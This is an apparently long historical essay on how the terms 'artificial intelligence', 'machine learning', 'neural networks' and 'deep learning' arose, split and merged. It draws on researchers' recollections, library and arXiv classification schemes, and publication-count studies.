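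The Dartmouth definition treats AI as whatever people would call intelligent in a human, so the category almost inevitably shrinks when people decide that a task needs less intelligence than they had thought. Paul Graham's 2002 phrase "short of AI" is a small example, since the spam filter he then built learned from data. This tendency has plenty of exceptions. Writers still routinely describe Deep Blue as AI decades after it beat Garry Kasparov, and people began to call neural networks AI because they worked.

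### From "neural networks" to "deep learning"

LeCun told Mitchell that by the late 1990s two other approaches had pushed neural networks out of the mainstream of machine learning. One was Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different facts depend on each other. The other was kernel methods, above all the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. There is a single best solution for that boundary, so mathematicians can prove a good deal about the method, whereas nobody could prove much about networks with many layers. Neural networks became "the topic of mockery". LeCun stopped working on them in 1996 and spent about five years on a method for compressing scanned documents.

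Hinton and LeCun remember the neglect of neural networks somewhat differently. LeCun insists that the networks already performed well and that people ignored them because the theory was unsatisfying. Hinton told Mitchell in an interview that the main thing missing was data and computing power, and that it was impossible to convince anybody while computers were slow, because the method worked only on small problems. The sceptics had a point at the time if Hinton is right, even if they drew too strong a conclusion from it. LeCun's account has better support for one kind of task, since his networks were reading bank cheques commercially in the mid-1990s.

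Around 2003 LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio set out to win the field back to neural networks. LeCun called this "a kind of 'conspiracy'" in Piatetsky's (2014) *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab*. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funded a research programme led by Hinton, and the three met regularly at workshops. According to LeCun's 2026 account, they "rebranded" neural networks as deep learning because the old name invited ridicule and the new one was a little broader, covering any complex learning machine with several non-linear steps. They no longer remember who proposed the phrase.

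In 2007 they proposed a workshop on the subject to NIPS, the leading conference on neural networks and machine learning, but the organizers rejected it. The group then used CIFAR's money to hold what LeCun calls a "pirate workshop", and hundreds of people came. LeCun regards it as the rebirth of the field. Reviewers had been rejecting most papers on neural networks, but after the workshop enough researchers were interested that some of them would end up as reviewers.

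Documents from the time support much of this. In August 2007, Hinton lectured on "deep generative models" and Bengio on "deep architectures" at CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), so "deep" was in use but still described the models. By 2009 the web page of an ICML (2009) workshop on learning feature hierarchies referred readers to "the deep learning workshop held at NIPS, Dec 2007", which confirms the name, place and month. In 2010 NIPS held an official workshop called *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Its abstract lists four kinds of deep learning method without using the word "neural" in the list, although at least three of them are neural networks. The fourth, sparse coding, describes each input as a mixture of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, which supports LeCun's claim that the new name was broader.

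The only evidence for the refusal is LeCun's account. The ICML page has nothing about a refusal, or about the 2007 workshop being unofficial. NIPS's *Call for Workshop Proposals* (2007) set a deadline of 3 August for official workshops on 7 and 8 December, and a committee with more proposals than rooms rejects some every year. NIPS was also open to the subject. Hinton gave a NIPS tutorial (2007) on deep belief nets, and in 2006 the conference accepted papers on training deep networks from both Bengio's group and LeCun's. LeCun's account of one rejected proposal is believable, but it doesn't show that NIPS banned the subject.

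LeCun exaggerates in other places too. He told Mitchell that in 2012 nobody could get a neural-network paper into CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, and that by 2014 nobody could get a paper in without neural networks. But CVPR accepted a paper on deep neural networks by Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2012. LeCun had reason to be annoyed, because all three reviewers were hostile to a paper his group had submitted. It described a system that labelled every pixel of an image and was 50 times faster than its nearest rival. One reviewer wondered why anybody would learn features that could be built in by hand.

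The motive is better supported than the details. The 2011 blog post that called "neural" a "once disreputable" word dates from when the names were still changing, and its writer had no need to justify the choice. The habit may also be older. LeCun told Communications of the ACM, for *Neural Net Worth*, that an early Hinton paper used coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks, though he did not identify the paper.

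In 2015 LeCun had given a more principled reason for avoiding "neural". In an interview with Lee Gomes, excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he agreed that he took pains to say "convolutional nets" and "units" instead of "convolutional neural nets" and "neurons". He said that many parts of his models had nothing to do with neuroscience, and that comparing them to the brain leads to hype. Both reasons can be true, but he gave the principled one while deep learning was still establishing itself in industry, and spoke most freely about mockery and rebranding after it had succeeded.

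### Hinton, Bengio and the word "AI"

Hinton would have preferred people not to call neural networks AI. He told Galanos that in the 1970s, and to some extent the 1980s, "AI" meant the symbolic work of people such as Newell, Simon and McCarthy, and that neural networks were an opposing approach. When neural networks began to work well and people started calling them AI, he tried to stop it. "That was hopeless", he said, because politicians, funders and industry all wanted to use the word. The label still irritates him, partly because governments now announce money for AI and researchers in symbolic AI ask for a share of it.

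Hinton's own usage was never that strict. In the same interview he said he went to Edinburgh in 1972 "as a graduate student in AI", though he worked on neural networks there from the start. *Deep Learning for AI*, a lecture he co-wrote, also treats the two approaches as rival paradigms within one field. He may have been describing how most people used "AI" in the 1970s more than how he used it himself.

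Bengio seems to have had no such objection. He called his talk at the 2007 summer school "Deep Architectures for Baby AI", several years before companies and governments took an interest. He told Communications of the ACM that neural networks had attracted him because they promised to explain something general about intelligence, and "AI" is a natural name for a subject with that aim. The three people most closely associated with deep learning therefore agreed about the method but disagreed about which field it belonged to. The one whose view did not prevail is now among the people most often called a founder of AI.

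### Schmidhuber's objection

Schmidhuber took the joke about a conspiracy seriously. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, his reply to the 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, he describes them as three collaborators with the same funder who "heavily cite each other". They had written that researchers brought together by CIFAR revived interest in deep networks around 2006, citing only papers from their own laboratories. Schmidhuber calls this misleading because by 2006 many researchers had been using networks of Ivakhnenko's type for decades.

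He also disputes the claim that "mainstream" researchers in computer vision and machine learning had abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. In 2011 his team's convolutional networks won a contest to recognize traffic signs. Their error rate was about half that of human readers and a third that of the next-best program, which LeCun had helped to write. LeCun could answer that the contest took place at a conference on neural networks, where people already accepted the approach. That would be a fair defence of the word "mainstream", but it wouldn't justify leaving the result out.

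Schmidhuber's complaint is about credit more than about the name. He accepts that people who popularize a method deserve credit for popularizing it, but not for inventing it. A new name makes the two easier to confuse, because a search for "deep learning" will find papers from 2007 onwards and few older ones. He returned to the subject in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, a point-by-point reply to the Turing Award given to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun and to the lecture they published in 2021.

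Schmidhuber nevertheless adopted the label "deep learning". He called his 1991 stack of networks a "neural history compressor", a name few outside the field would recognize, but by 2013 he was presenting it under the title *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*.

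## How machine learning separated from AI and rejoined it

Much of what people now call machine learning developed between the 1950s and the 1980s, largely outside symbolic AI, in pattern recognition, a branch of engineering with its own problems, funders and conferences. A different and much smaller group, mostly symbolic AI researchers, made "machine learning" the name of a field in the 1980s. They used few of pattern recognition's methods. The name gradually came to cover those methods too, mainly in the 1990s, and after 2012 newspapers and companies began to call the combined field AI.

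### Machines that read letters

*Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020) traces many of machine learning's basic ideas to engineers who tried to build reading machines. Two of them, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, spoke at the 1955 session on learning machines in Los Angeles. They had worked over lunch and after hours on getting a computer to tell a printed A from a printed O.

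The computer stored each letter as a grid of 90 by 90 cells, with 1 for black and 0 for white. One operation, averaging, removed stray 1s surrounded by 0s. Another, edging, kept only the 1s whose surroundings were lopsided enough, which brought out edges and corners. A suitable sequence of these operations turned a letter into a few blobs, which the program could count. Selfridge accepted any sequence whose counts differed between the As and the Os in a set of labelled examples. A person or a computer could find such a sequence by trial and error, so nobody had to define the letter A. But counting blobs cannot distinguish a C from a U, so new letters might need new features.

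By the 1960s engineers had built many reading machines but had no good way to compare them. John Munson's group at Stanford Research Institute worked on a program to read the sheets on which programmers wrote Fortran code by hand. The group took samples from 12 people and tested the program on the writing of four others, where it got 80% of the characters right. Munson warned that such a figure depended on how a laboratory had collected, scanned and cleaned up its samples, so a rival's 90% on different handwriting was not necessarily a better result.

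C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation had proposed a partial remedy in 1957, using statistical decision theory. Chow assigned a loss to every possible decision, because some mistakes matter more than others. Reading a 4 as a 9 may be worse than printing an asterisk, which means a clerk has to look at the page. Suppose the loss is 10 for a wrong digit, 1 for an asterisk and 0 for a correct digit. If the machine gives a probability of 0.8 to 4 and 0.2 to 9, printing "4" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the machine should print an asterisk. If the probability of 4 is 0.95, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the machine should print the digit. Programmers still train most neural networks by reducing a loss function.

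In 1962 Norman Abramson and David Braverman described pattern recognition as learning the statistical characteristics of patterns from earlier examples. Mendon-Plasek points out that their paper contains every element of what is now called supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, but doesn't use the word "supervised". By 1964 other researchers were contrasting supervised learning with "nonsupervised" learning, in which nobody supplies the categories. Textbooks still divide machine learning this way.

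Many engineers ignored this theory until the early 1970s because their machines worked well enough on their own data. Mendon-Plasek's account explains where the standard treatment of classification came from, but it fits some other parts of machine learning less well. Samuel's checkers program, for example, learned by playing against itself, and later work based on it drew less on reading machines.

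### What divided the two groups

Mendon-Plasek (2021), in *How 1950s ideas about creativity in machine learning*, cites Allen Newell for the observation that machine learning researchers had already split off from the future AI community by 1955. But Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dates only the start of the disputes to 1955 and considers the separation essentially complete by 1965. He recalls that until the early 1960s, everyone interested in mechanical accounts of the mind knew the others' work and went to the same conferences. The later date fits the documents better, because Newell and Selfridge spoke in the same session in March 1955 and the Dartmouth proposal of that August included neuron nets among its topics.

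In Newell's account, pattern recognition engineers and AI researchers disagreed mainly about how to describe an intelligent system. The engineers used continuous variables, such as voltages, probabilities and connection strengths, in which a tiny change can slightly alter the output. AI researchers used programs that manipulated symbols. A step in a proof, for example, is either allowed or not, with no degrees in between. Newell remembers AI researchers being proud that their programs contained no multiplications, at a time when people measured a computation by how many multiplications it needed.

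Other differences went along with this one:

| | Pattern recognition | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Describes systems with | continuous variables | symbols and programs |
| Typical tasks | recognizing letters, speech and images | playing games, proving theorems, solving puzzles |
| Looks for ideas in | neurophysiology | psychology |
| Concentrates on | learning | performing the task |
| University department | electrical engineering | computer science |

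These choices did not have to go together. Samuel's program played a game, as AI programs did, but learned numerical weights, as pattern recognizers did. Newell thought that researchers at first combined the choices in many ways and only gradually split into two camps. University departments then made the division hard to reverse. Newell thought pattern recognition and AI should "by almost any account" have been a single field.

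Differences in funding probably widened the gap between pattern recognition and AI. According to Mendon-Plasek, pattern recognition projects often served a particular military need and took place in company laboratories such as those of Bell, IBM and General Electric. ARPA, the US defence research agency, gave AI groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford money with few conditions. In 1971 the organizers of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. Newell says the decision only confirmed a split that had already happened.

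Newell calls himself a partisan, warns readers to beware, and cites no single event that marks the break in 1965. Mendon-Plasek worked from archives and technical papers and describes much the same division, but also draws on Newell's essay, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The 1971 decision is the firmest evidence because it was an official act. Even then, the separation was incomplete. Newell writes that recognition returned to AI through robotics between 1965 and 1975, because a robot that moves around a room has to see where it is going.

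### Symbolic AI takes the name

Learning returned to AI in a form that suited people who worked with symbols. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, gives much of the credit to Patrick Winston, a student of Marvin Minsky. Winston's program took line drawings of structures that were or were not arches as input, and learned a description in words and relations. It might describe an arch as two blocks that do not touch but together support a roof.

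Mitchell's doctoral thesis introduced a method called version spaces, which keeps every rule that agrees with the examples so far. Suppose objects are small or large and red or blue, and a rule may specify the size, the colour, both or neither. That gives nine possible rules. The first example is a small red object that belongs to the category being learned, which leaves four rules: "small and red", "small", "red" and "anything". The second is a large red object that does not belong, which rules out "red" and "anything". The program can now request the classification of a small blue object. If that object belongs, only "small" is left and the program can stop.

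Such a method looks for a single correct rule. Thomas Dietterich, who was a graduate student at the time, later told Mitchell that researchers believed there was a "right answer" to their learning problems. A program that found a different logical expression seemed to have failed, even if the expression was just as accurate on the training examples. "It was not a field of statistics", Dietterich said, and researchers had no settled practice of setting some examples aside for testing.

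In 1980 Jaime Carbonell, Ryszard Michalski and Mitchell organized the first machine learning workshop, at Carnegie Mellon. Dietterich remembers about thirty people and "probably thirty completely different talks". He recalls that the psychologist John Anderson spoke about models of human thought. Ross Quinlan presented ID3, a program that learned decision trees from examples. Quinlan had written it to predict the winner of a simple chess ending, and got it to about 95% accuracy, then to 100% a year later. Mitchell and Dietterich both thought his talk was the most interesting. Mitchell says that by 2010 decision trees were probably among the most widely used methods in commercial machine learning.

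The three organizers, Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell, also edited *Machine Learning: An Artificial Intelligence Approach*, a 1983 collection that included Herbert Simon's essay on why machines should learn. The subtitle suggests that they knew of other approaches and wanted to distinguish theirs. In a survey from about the same time, they wrote that machine learning "has always been an integral part of artificial intelligence". They expected it to reduce the labour of writing ever more knowledge into AI systems by hand.

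The journal *Machine Learning* followed in 1986. In *On Machine Learning*, its founding editor, Langley (1986), wrote that early AI researchers had paid considerable attention to learning, but that learning went with pattern recognition when AI and pattern recognition developed separate identities. Langley described machine learning as a "new field" that was much closer to its parents, AI and cognitive science, than to pattern recognition. Langley added that machine learning researchers, like those in AI, preferred symbols to numbers but did not exclude numbers.

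In keeping with this, the first issue contained Quinlan's survey of decision trees and papers on learning from single examples by explaining them, on a program that retraced the discoveries of early chemists, and on an attempt by Newell and two colleagues at a complete model of a learning mind. Langley counted scientific discovery and reasoning by analogy as machine learning, although he admitted that they often involved no learning in the narrow sense. He was not very fond of the name "machine learning". He wrote that it had the same benefits and problems as "artificial intelligence", but that both terms were "here to stay".

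In 1986, machine learning was a field within AI, as the nested diagram shows. But the field left out most of the methods now in the diagram's machine-learning circle. An engineer who trained a letter reader by adjusting weights would normally have called the work pattern recognition. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), write that early papers from the machine learning community read as if they came from a different field. *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025) likewise credits the spread of the term in the 1980s to people who considered themselves AI researchers.

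Neural network researchers founded another venue, the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), which first met in 1987. Its name contains neither "machine learning" nor "artificial intelligence". The organizers kept the full name after it became a leading conference for all of machine learning, but changed the abbreviation to NeurIPS in 2018 after a campaign against the old one. The name of the International Conference on Learning Representations, founded in 2013, also contains neither term.

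### Shared data and the turn to statistics

While David Aha was a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, where Langley also worked, he put a collection of data sets online for anyone to download. Researchers call it the UCI repository. It largely solved Munson's problem, because two programs tested on the same examples are easy to compare. It also changed which programs looked good, because a table of percentages doesn't show whether people can read a program's rules. Readable rules had been one of the attractions of symbolic learning.

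Funders pushed in a similar direction. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how DARPA, the successor to ARPA, promoted the common task framework because it wanted a way to decide which projects to fund. Usually, all teams receive the same training data, and a referee scores their programs on examples they have not seen. The paper argues that the framework helped to move research from symbolic AI towards machine learning. That is plausible, since winning such a contest requires only a low error rate, regardless of how the program works.

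Real data also contain mistakes, which can mislead a method that looks for one exact rule. Suppose the teacher in the version-space example wrongly answers that the small blue object does not belong. The program then eliminates every rule except "small and red". In a spam filter that adjusts weights, one wrong label among thousands makes almost no difference.

Probability entered the subject from theoretical computer science too. In 1984 Leslie Valiant asked how many random examples a program needs to be probably approximately correct, meaning that it will usually find a rule with few errors. A standard form of the answer, for a program that picks any rule consistent with its examples, is

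m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where m is the number of examples, H the number of possible rules, ε the error rate one will accept and δ the acceptable chance of failure. With the nine rules above and both ε and δ at 0.05, 104 examples are enough. With a million possible rules, 337 are enough, because only the logarithm of their number counts. The result assumes that future examples come from the same source as the training examples. Mitchell says that this way of framing the problem made a theory of learning possible.

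Mitchell says that in the 1990s statistical methods entered a field that had been "pretty much statistics free". One example is ensemble learning, in which several classifiers vote. If three classifiers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. The computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed a theory of such methods, and the statistician Leo Breiman connected them with the statistical practice of repeatedly sampling the same data. Michael Jordan, a Berkeley researcher who works in both fields, told Mitchell that computer scientists and statisticians had invented ensembles independently.

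Mendon-Plasek dates the merger earlier, saying that pattern recognition blended into machine learning in the 1970s and that AI absorbed the result in the 1980s. Mendon-Plasek traces a set of methods, while Mitchell traces the community he helped to found. Langley still treated that community as separate from pattern recognition in 1986, which supports the later date for the community, though not necessarily for the methods. Hardt and Recht also deny that machine learning simply evolved from the pattern recognition of the 1960s, "at least not culturally and not historically".

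Some founders disliked what their field had become. Kiri Wagstaff's *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) quotes Carbonell, who complained in 1992, as editor of *Machine Learning*, about researchers who measured accuracy on the Irvine data "without regard to performance on a larger external task". According to Wagstaff, Langley argued in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011) that the archive had drawn too much effort into classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers) at the expense of other problems. Several topics from Langley's 1986 editorial, such as learning grammars and discovering scientific laws, are hard to score as a percentage of correct answers.

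Wagstaff's figures give this some support. Among 148 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, 55 (37%) used data from the archive, and 34 (23%) used only archive or artificial data. Most papers therefore used something else. The figures cover only one year, and they cannot show whether the archive caused the narrowing or suited people who already preferred classification.

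Deep networks later did so well on a much larger benchmark, ImageNet, that pattern classification became "the new artificial intelligence" in the popular media, as Hardt and Recht put it. AI researchers had excluded pure pattern recognition from their main conference in 1971, but forty years later the public used "AI" mainly for methods that grew out of pattern recognition.

### Where libraries and archives file machine learning

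Classification schemes are a useful check on these recollections because their compilers had to decide where to put each subject. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, publishes a scheme for labelling papers. Both ACM (1991) and ACM (1998) list "Learning" as I.2.6, under I.2, "Artificial Intelligence". In the 1998 scheme, "Pattern Recognition" has its own heading, I.5, at the same level as AI.

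The entry for computer vision, also under AI, has a cross-reference to pattern recognition, but the entry for learning refers only to K.3.2, a heading for computer science education. The separation that Newell described therefore remained in the catalogue long after researchers had begun to mix the methods.

ACM (2012) replaced this scheme with one that lists "Machine learning" alongside "Artificial intelligence", as one of eight subjects under "Computing methodologies". Pattern recognition no longer appears at that level. The new scheme came out in the same year as the ImageNet result, but ACM had presumably drafted most of it before then, so the promotion was probably a response to two decades of growth and not to deep learning. Listing the two subjects separately doesn't mean that ACM considers them unrelated, because the 2012 scheme is "poly-hierarchical" and a topic can have more than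 one parent, whereas the old codes gave each topic a single place.

The website arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, has long described its cs.AI category as covering all of AI except areas with their own categories, such as machine learning. The cs.LG category covers all machine learning research, including applications. The statistics section also has a category, stat.ML, for machine learning papers with a statistical or theoretical basis.

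The arXiv categories cs.LG, in computer science, and stat.ML, in statistics, are both called "Machine Learning", so a paper filed under both has the same subject name listed twice. One example is the paper on comparing graphs that appears first in *Authors and titles for October 2016* (2016), a page of cs.LG papers.

These schemes are better evidence of how papers are sorted than of what researchers believe about the fields. arXiv excludes machine learning from cs.AI largely to divide the work among moderators. arXiv also borrowed from ACM, so the two schemes are not independent evidence. A copy of arXiv's descriptions kept by rOpenSci, an organization that makes software for researchers, uses ACM's old codes to explain several categories. Still, an author who follows the nested diagram and files a paper on neural networks only under cs.AI has chosen the wrong category.

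### AI or statistics

People who regard machine learning as a part of AI can point to its earliest texts. Turing proposed educating a child machine, learning is the only feature of intelligence named in the Dartmouth proposal's conjecture, and Samuel described his aim in nearly the same terms as the proposal. Carbonell and colleagues had good grounds for calling machine learning "integral" to AI, but "always" is harder to defend. By Langley's account, learning research left AI along with pattern recognition, and Newell dates its revival there only from 1975. Learning was integral to AI's aims throughout, but it was integral to most AI researchers' work only before and after that gap.

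The case for counting machine learning as part of statistics starts earlier. Alexander Gammerman, in the 1996 lecture *Machine Learning: Progress and Prospects*, suggested that the subject might go back to the 1930s, when Ronald Fisher developed discriminant analysis, a method for finding a rule that separates two kinds of measurements. Fisher tried it on measurements of iris petals and sepals, which later became one of the best-known data sets in the Irvine archive. But this doesn't settle whether machine learning belongs to statistics, since Fisher wanted to classify irises and had no interest in machines that learn.

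In a 2001 article, "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", Breiman described two ways to study how nature turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into an output, such as a heart attack. Statisticians in the data-modelling culture assume a formula for the process, estimate its constants and draw conclusions from them. People in the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts the output well on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and thought this had led them to doubtful conclusions and kept them away from interesting problems. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, describe the result as two separate research communities.

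In Breiman's view, the fields differ in purpose, and the same method can belong to both. A statistician might fit the spam filter's logistic regression to learn whether exclamation marks really make spam more likely, and how sure one can be, while a programmer would fit the same formula and check how many messages it puts in the wrong folder.

The statisticians David Cox and Bradley Efron objected, in comments published with the article, that prediction is often not what people need. A doctor wants to know whether a drug works, and an accurate black box may not help. Cox added that people often have to predict under conditions quite unlike those in which they collected the data, where understanding the process matters more. These are strong objections to the idea that all statisticians should switch to the other group, but they don't undermine Breiman's description of the two groups.

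Jordan objected to the label "AI" in a 2018 essay, "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet". He wrote that most of what the public called AI was what researchers had called machine learning for decades, and that much of it did things like detecting fraud or managing supply chains, without trying to imitate a person. He also found it ironic that Norbert Wiener's programme, with its statistics, control theory and signals, had succeeded under a name that McCarthy had invented partly to get away from Wiener.

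The essay's main example is a medical scan. When Jordan's wife was pregnant, a geneticist saw white spots on her ultrasound and put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan found that the figure came from a British study done ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. The newer machine showed more spots, and many of them were probably noise. Imitating a human doctor better would not have caught the error, since a human doctor made it. The people who built the system needed to keep track of where their data came from, and Jordan feared that enthusiasm about thinking machines would distract them from such work.

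Jordan's description of machine learning is arguably out of date. Programs that learn from data now hold conversations and write software. "AI" is a natural name for them, since using language was among the first goals for machines in the Dartmouth proposal. Jordan's example of the scan is harder to answer, because a system that can hold a conversation can still rely on figures from the wrong scanner.

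Jordan has since told Mitchell that machine learning and statistics are "two sides of the same coin", with machine learning closer to engineering and statistics more cautious. *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* agrees that they try to solve essentially the same problems, but says machine learning also aims to imitate humans to build autonomous learning systems, an aim statistics does not share. Jordan thought most machine learning didn't have that aim. So even people who start from statistics disagree about whether machine learning is trying to produce intelligence, and their answer largely determines whether they think "AI" is the right name for it.

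How people write the field's history also affects where it seems to belong. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog observe that machine learning's practitioners keep its connection with AI strong, and its connections with pattern recognition and operations research looser, through the people and ideas they include in its history. Mitchell's lecture, for example, goes from Turing and Samuel through the perceptron to Winston's arches, and leaves out Chow and the reading machines.

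## Counting the terms in publications

Two searches of one database found 13,310 and 532,314 journal articles on artificial intelligence from the same ten years. Publication counts are the best evidence of what thousands of researchers wrote, rather than what a few of them remember. But most counts measure research on a subject under any name, not how often a term is used. They suggest that research on neural networks was growing well before 2012, and that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became common in papers only several years after that. They don't show whether technical success or money brought the phrase back.

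### Two groups of authors

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) uses a February 2018 search of the Web of Science, a large subscription database of research publications. The search found 27,656 publications with "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords, and the paper maps the 100 authors these publications cited most. The map links two authors when the same publication cites both, which is called co-citation. If 500 papers cite both Hinton and LeCun but only 20 cite both Hinton and McCarthy, the map links Hinton much more strongly to LeCun. A program then identified two groups of authors, with many links within each group and few between them.

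The French text of the article, *La revanche des neurones* (2018), lists some members of each group. One group centres on Rumelhart, Hinton and LeCun and also includes Leo Breiman, Tom Mitchell and Vladimir Vapnik. The other includes McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, along with critics of symbolic AI such as the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

Cardon and colleagues call the first group connectionist, but that name is too narrow. The group includes Vapnik, who helped to invent the support vector machine, a rival of neural networks, so it looks more like machine learning as a whole. Co-citation doesn't mean agreement, and the critics appear in the other group because people who cite Minsky often cite his opponents too. The map supports the recollections that there were two separate communities. It also shows that papers containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" drew on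 both, but it can't show when that began because it pools all years.

For a second comparison, they built two collections from keywords. The connectionist collection has 106,278 publications with terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network", and the symbolic collection has 65,522 with terms such as "expert system", "knowledge representation" and "logic programming". For each period from 1935 to 2005, their timeline plots the number of works from that period cited by the connectionist papers, divided by the number cited by the symbolic papers. The connectionist papers cite more works from the early years, the symbolic papers cite more from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and the connectionist papers again cite more from the mid-1990s on.

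The timeline begins before anyone had built a neural network or an expert system, so it presumably dates citations by when the cited work was published, not by when it was cited. If so, it measures how influential each work eventually became. Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a kind of recurrent network, in 1997. Most of the paper's citations came much later, but they would still count towards the connectionist lead in the 1990s. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of what researchers were reading at the time.

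The connectionist query also leaves out the phrase "machine learning". A paper on decision trees or support vector machines is in neither collection unless it contains one of the search terms. The ratio therefore compares neural networks with symbolic AI, and can't show when machine learning overtook symbolic AI or when people began to use "machine learning" and "AI" interchangeably. The two collections also overlap. DeepMind's 2016 paper on its Go program has both "deep neural networks" and "tree search" in its title, so it matches both queries.

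### The spread of deep learning

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, tracked the spread of deep learning into other sciences. To choose search terms, they trained Word2Vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, on 197,439 abstracts in computer science, mathematics and statistics. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. They took the terms whose lists were close to that of "deep learning", removed single words and very general phrases, and kept the 30 most frequent. A Web of Science search for these terms found 260,459 publications from 1990 to 2018.

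The total depends heavily on "neural network", one of the 30 search terms. A search for "deep learning" alone returns 15,085 publications, while a search of the same literature for "deep learning" or "neural network" returns 219,782. Of these, 204,697 (93%) contain "neural network" but not "deep learning". The other 28 terms together add only 40,677 publications.

Whether the larger total measures deep learning depends on how the term is defined. Many of the additional papers come from the 1990s and 2000s, when networks often had a single hidden layer. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that "without neural networks, there would be no deep learning", although that doesn't make every neural network deep. They found a similar overall pattern when they counted only terms beginning with "deep". The sample is broad in other ways too, since one of the 18 references they identify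 as most influential is a paper on particle swarm optimization, a search method that does not need a neural network.

Publications grew in two waves. Annual growth was about 10% around 2005, slowed around 2010, and then rose to about 20% by 2018. The first wave is hard to reconcile with LeCun's recollection that neural networks were mocked, unless the mockery came mainly from leading machine learning researchers while engineers elsewhere kept using the networks. The first wave also fits Schmidhuber's complaint that the usual story leaves such people out.

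During the second wave, deep learning spread beyond computer science. The share of life-science papers on deep learning that the database also classed as computer science fell from about 70% in 1990 to about 20% in 2018. Deep learning papers still made up only 0.3% of all life-science publications in 2018, but that share had grown by 47% in one year.

### What counts as an AI paper

*Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (Liu, Shapira and Yue, 2021) applied four published search strategies to the same set of Web of Science journal articles from January 2010 to 28 May 2020.

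| Search strategy | Articles found |
|---|---|
| The phrase "artificial intelligence" only | 13,310 |
| Keywords taken from papers with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title | 57,993 |
| Liu and colleagues' own list | 337,174 |
| The World Intellectual Property Organization's list | 532,314 |

The third search includes everything the first one found, so only about 4% of the articles that Liu and colleagues count as AI research have the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords. The other 96% contain narrower terms or no name for the field, so it was Liu and colleagues who classified them as AI.

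Liu and colleagues started from ten core terms, including "machine learning", "deep learning", "neural network" and "expert system", and tested each further term by its hit ratio, the share of the term's articles that a search for the core terms also returns. They accepted terms above 70% and rejected those below 30%. For each term in between, they read 25 abstracts that the core search had not returned. "Representation learning" scored 67%, and 24 of its 25 abstracts were relevant, so they included it. A search for the term returned only 793 articles from about ten years, which may help explain why so many versions of the nested diagram leave it out.

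"Logistic regression" scored 2%. A search for the term returned 177,869 articles, most of which had nothing to do with AI research. Yet if the nested diagram is taken literally, every medical study that fits a logistic regression counts as AI. The World Intellectual Property Organization's list includes the term, which is one reason its total is so large.

Their test also disadvantages symbolic AI. Six of the ten core terms concern learning or neural networks, so a term from another part of the field is likely to score badly. "Knowledge representation" scored 20%, "logic programming" 15% and "automated reasoning" 13%, and all three failed. Some papers on these subjects may still be included, because Liu and colleagues also added every article in the database's AI category.

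For *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023), Lu, Tang and Zhou had students label 4,000 articles as AI or not. Their definition required AI to involve "some form of statistical learning", so a hand-written knowledge base would not count. Against these labels, 98% of the articles that Liu and colleagues' search found were AI, but the search missed a third of the AI articles. Lu, Tang and Zhou's own program, which combines a language model with keywords and subject categories, missed only 3%. It did better partly because the labels followed their own definition of AI.

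Two methods can also give nearly the same total while choosing different papers. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared four methods on about 72 million publications from 2010 onwards. One assigned papers to fields partly by comparing their text with Wikipedia articles, and found 2.72 million on AI or machine learning. Another, a classifier trained on arXiv's subject labels, found 2.71 million. Only 56% of the papers each of these two methods chose were also chosen by the other. Together, the four methods picked out 5 million papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000.

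They also tried the methods on 88,305 papers from leading AI and machine learning conferences. A list of 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords found half of the papers, and the arXiv classifier found 81%. Some of the misses were not mistakes. For example, one paper the classifier rejected measures trade on an anonymous online marketplace and counted as AI only because of the conference where it appeared.

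Searches also pick up papers on unrelated subjects. "AI" stands for artificial insemination in more than 10,500 publications in the Web of Science, so Liu and colleagues left the abbreviation out. "Neural network" can refer to real neurons, though Bianchini and colleagues considered this a problem only in neuroscience. It makes figures for that field harder to interpret. For example, *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) reports AI keywords in 26,374 of 855,691 papers. "Deep learning" also matches education research on studying for understanding. Such papers distort the counts most in the early years, when few computer scientists used the phrase, so they can make its rise look slower than it was.

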